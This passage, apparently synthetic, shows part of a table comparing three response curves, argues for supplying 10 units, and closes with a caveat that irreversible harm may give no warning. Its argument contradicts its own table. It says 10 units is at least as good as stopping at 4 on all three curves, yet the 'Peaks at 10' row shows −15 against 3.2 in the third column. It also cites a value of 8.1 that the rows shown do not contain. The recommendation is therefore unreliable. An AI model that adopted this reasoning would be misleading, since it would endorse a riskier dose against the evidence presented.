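| Levels off at 4 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Peaks at 10 | 3.2 | 5.0 | −15 |
| Average | 3.2 | 5.4 | 4.1 |

Supplying 10 units has the highest average and is at least as good as stopping at 4 on all three curves. It also provides information much faster than taking more measurements between 0 and 4 units would. If each measurement has a typical error of 1, the average of ten measurements at 10 units would have a typical error of about 0.3, small enough to distinguish 8.1, 5.0 and 3.2. The system could then continue, stop or go back.

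Going back works only if the harm is visible and reversible. If people die at 9 units, measurements at 8 might give no warning, and the first measurement at 10 would come too late.
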